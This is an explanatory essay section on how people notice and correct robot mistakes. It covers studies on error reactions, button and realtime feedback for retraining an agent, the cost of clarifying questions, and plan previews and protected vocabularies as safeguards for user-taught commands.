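### Who notices the mistake

A robot that is confident but wrong has no reason to ask. Code can also do the wrong thing without raising an error, as GPT-5.1's drawing library did when it painted the wrong tiles, so often only a person can notice the mistake.

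For *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), Stiber, Khan and colleagues left a coffee-making robot in a university hallway for about three weeks. They sometimes had it make mistakes on purpose, such as not putting a cup under the machine. People visibly reacted to 98% of its 43 errors, but took 19 seconds on average to do so. Their reactions would also be hard for a robot to interpret, because people laughed after 35% of errors but also laughed in 33% of the interactions at moments when nothing had gone wrong.

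A button gives a clearer signal. In *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (Terashima, Yano and colleagues, 2026), customers in a mock restaurant could press a button to tell the robot that something had failed, and a language model then inferred what had failed. The robot completed 21 of 38 orders (55%) without the button and 43 of 50 (86%) with it. But the button rescued only 8 of those 43 orders. Without those 8, the rate would still have been 70%, so about half the improvement must have another cause, perhaps that different people took part. Some customers never noticed the robot's mistake, even though they were watching closely at a public event.

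### Approval and disapproval while the agent works

The button corrects one order, but the robot learns nothing from it that would help with the next one. In the 2023 study *Continual Learning for Instruction Following from Realtime Feedback*, Suhr and Artzi used people's reactions to retrain an agent. The agent played CerealBar, a game in which two partners move around a simulated world collecting sets of matching cards. A person typed instructions, and the agent carried them out in small actions such as turning left or moving forward. The person could signal approval or disapproval at any moment.

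To turn these signals into training data, the researchers gave each action $i$ a reward

$$r_i = \text{sgn} \sum_j f_j$$

where each approval $f_j$ counts as +1 and each disapproval as −1. The sum covers signals that arrived between that action and the next, after a correction of 0.2 seconds for reaction time. Only 63% of actions received a reward this way, partly because people wait to see where the agent is going. An action without one therefore took the reward of the next action that had one, up to eight actions later, which raised the share to 82%.

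Over eleven rounds of play and retraining, with 46,573 instructions in total, the agent improved from carrying out 66.7% of instructions correctly to 82.1%. Players might have become better at instructing it, so Suhr and Artzi then ran the first and last agents side by side without telling players which was which. The first agent now carried out 70.4% of instructions correctly and the last 83.6%. About a fifth of the improvement therefore came from the players, and the rest from training.

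As the agent improved, the players' instructions stayed at about the same length, and the share that asked for several cards at once fell from 6.5% to 3.7%. Suhr and Artzi suggest that multi-card instructions were riskier, because an early error could lead to others that the player then had to undo.

This kind of feedback would be less informative for a taught command. Disapproval after "turn left" clearly refers to the turn, but after "pack" it could mean that the robot chose the wrong candy, used the wrong bag or learned a bad definition. The reaction-time correction would also need rethinking for people who take 19 seconds to respond.

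### What questions cost

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, propose a score that combines accuracy with the number of questions:

$$U = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \text{questions per step}}$$

A score that penalizes questions gives 0.6 both to a robot that is right 60% of the time without asking and to one that is right 90% of the time but asks at every other step. In tests with simulated people, robots that could ask scored higher than those that never did. The score is convenient for comparing systems, but it treats all mistakes equally, so bringing the wrong mug counts as much as giving a toddler a knife.

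The timing and wording of a question also matter. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) cite an experiment in which people interrupted in the middle of a computer task were slower, made more errors and felt more anxious than people interrupted at a natural break. They add that a hard-to-answer question can lead to a wrong answer and further questions.

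Asking can also make people less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use a text assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. For half of them, the assistant asked two questions before answering. Those people spent 55 seconds reviewing an answer, while the others spent 81. They also accepted 52% of answers with a planted error, compared with 39% for the others, and were most likely to miss an error on a topic the assistant had asked about. If the same happens with robots, someone who has just told a robot which bag to use may be less likely to notice when it uses another.

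### Three safeguards for a new command

| Safeguard | What it can catch or prevent | What it misses | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Showing the plan before acting | A wrong step in the present case | A rule that goes wrong only in later cases | The user has to check it each time |
| Protecting core words | A definition that changes what older commands do | A new command that is itself wrong | Users can't change the basic words |
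| Separate vocabularies | One person's "pack" replacing another's | Mistakes in a person's own definitions | More teaching, and the robot must know who is speaking |

Protecting core words is the easiest of these for users, who have nothing extra to do. Voxelurn needed this protection to stop ambiguity from spreading. A robot with a language-model planner would need it in both the program and the planner. The program can easily prevent `pickup` from being overwritten, but the planner could still start interpreting the words "pick up" differently.

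The argument for giving each user a separate vocabulary is that people mean different things by the same word. ProVox's users, for example, gave "pack" at least three meanings. But separate vocabularies prevent sharing, and Flipper's users saved the most typing when they could use each other's definitions. A reasonable compromise would be to let people borrow a command but not change the owner's version.

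Showing the plan is the only one of the three that lets the user catch a bad definition before the robot moves, but people aren't very good at this. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people reviewed a simulated assistant's plans for jobs such as paying a credit card bill. On the three tasks that began with a flawed plan, they correctly judged whether to trust it only 3% to 27% of the time, depending on the task and the version of the assistant. Letting people edit the plans slightly lowered the plans' average quality, mostly because people made good ones worse.

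Those plans were text, and people may find movement easier to judge. *SHRIMP* (2026) lets users step through a robot's plan in a simulation and revise it. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) displays the robot's upcoming path over the real workspace, so a person can intervene before an error.

Like the displays in Voxelurn and Vocal Sandbox, these previews show only the current case. For a newly taught command, the robot could also preview a second case with something changed. Someone who had just taught "pack" with the candy would then see where the toy car would go, and could correct the definition before using it.
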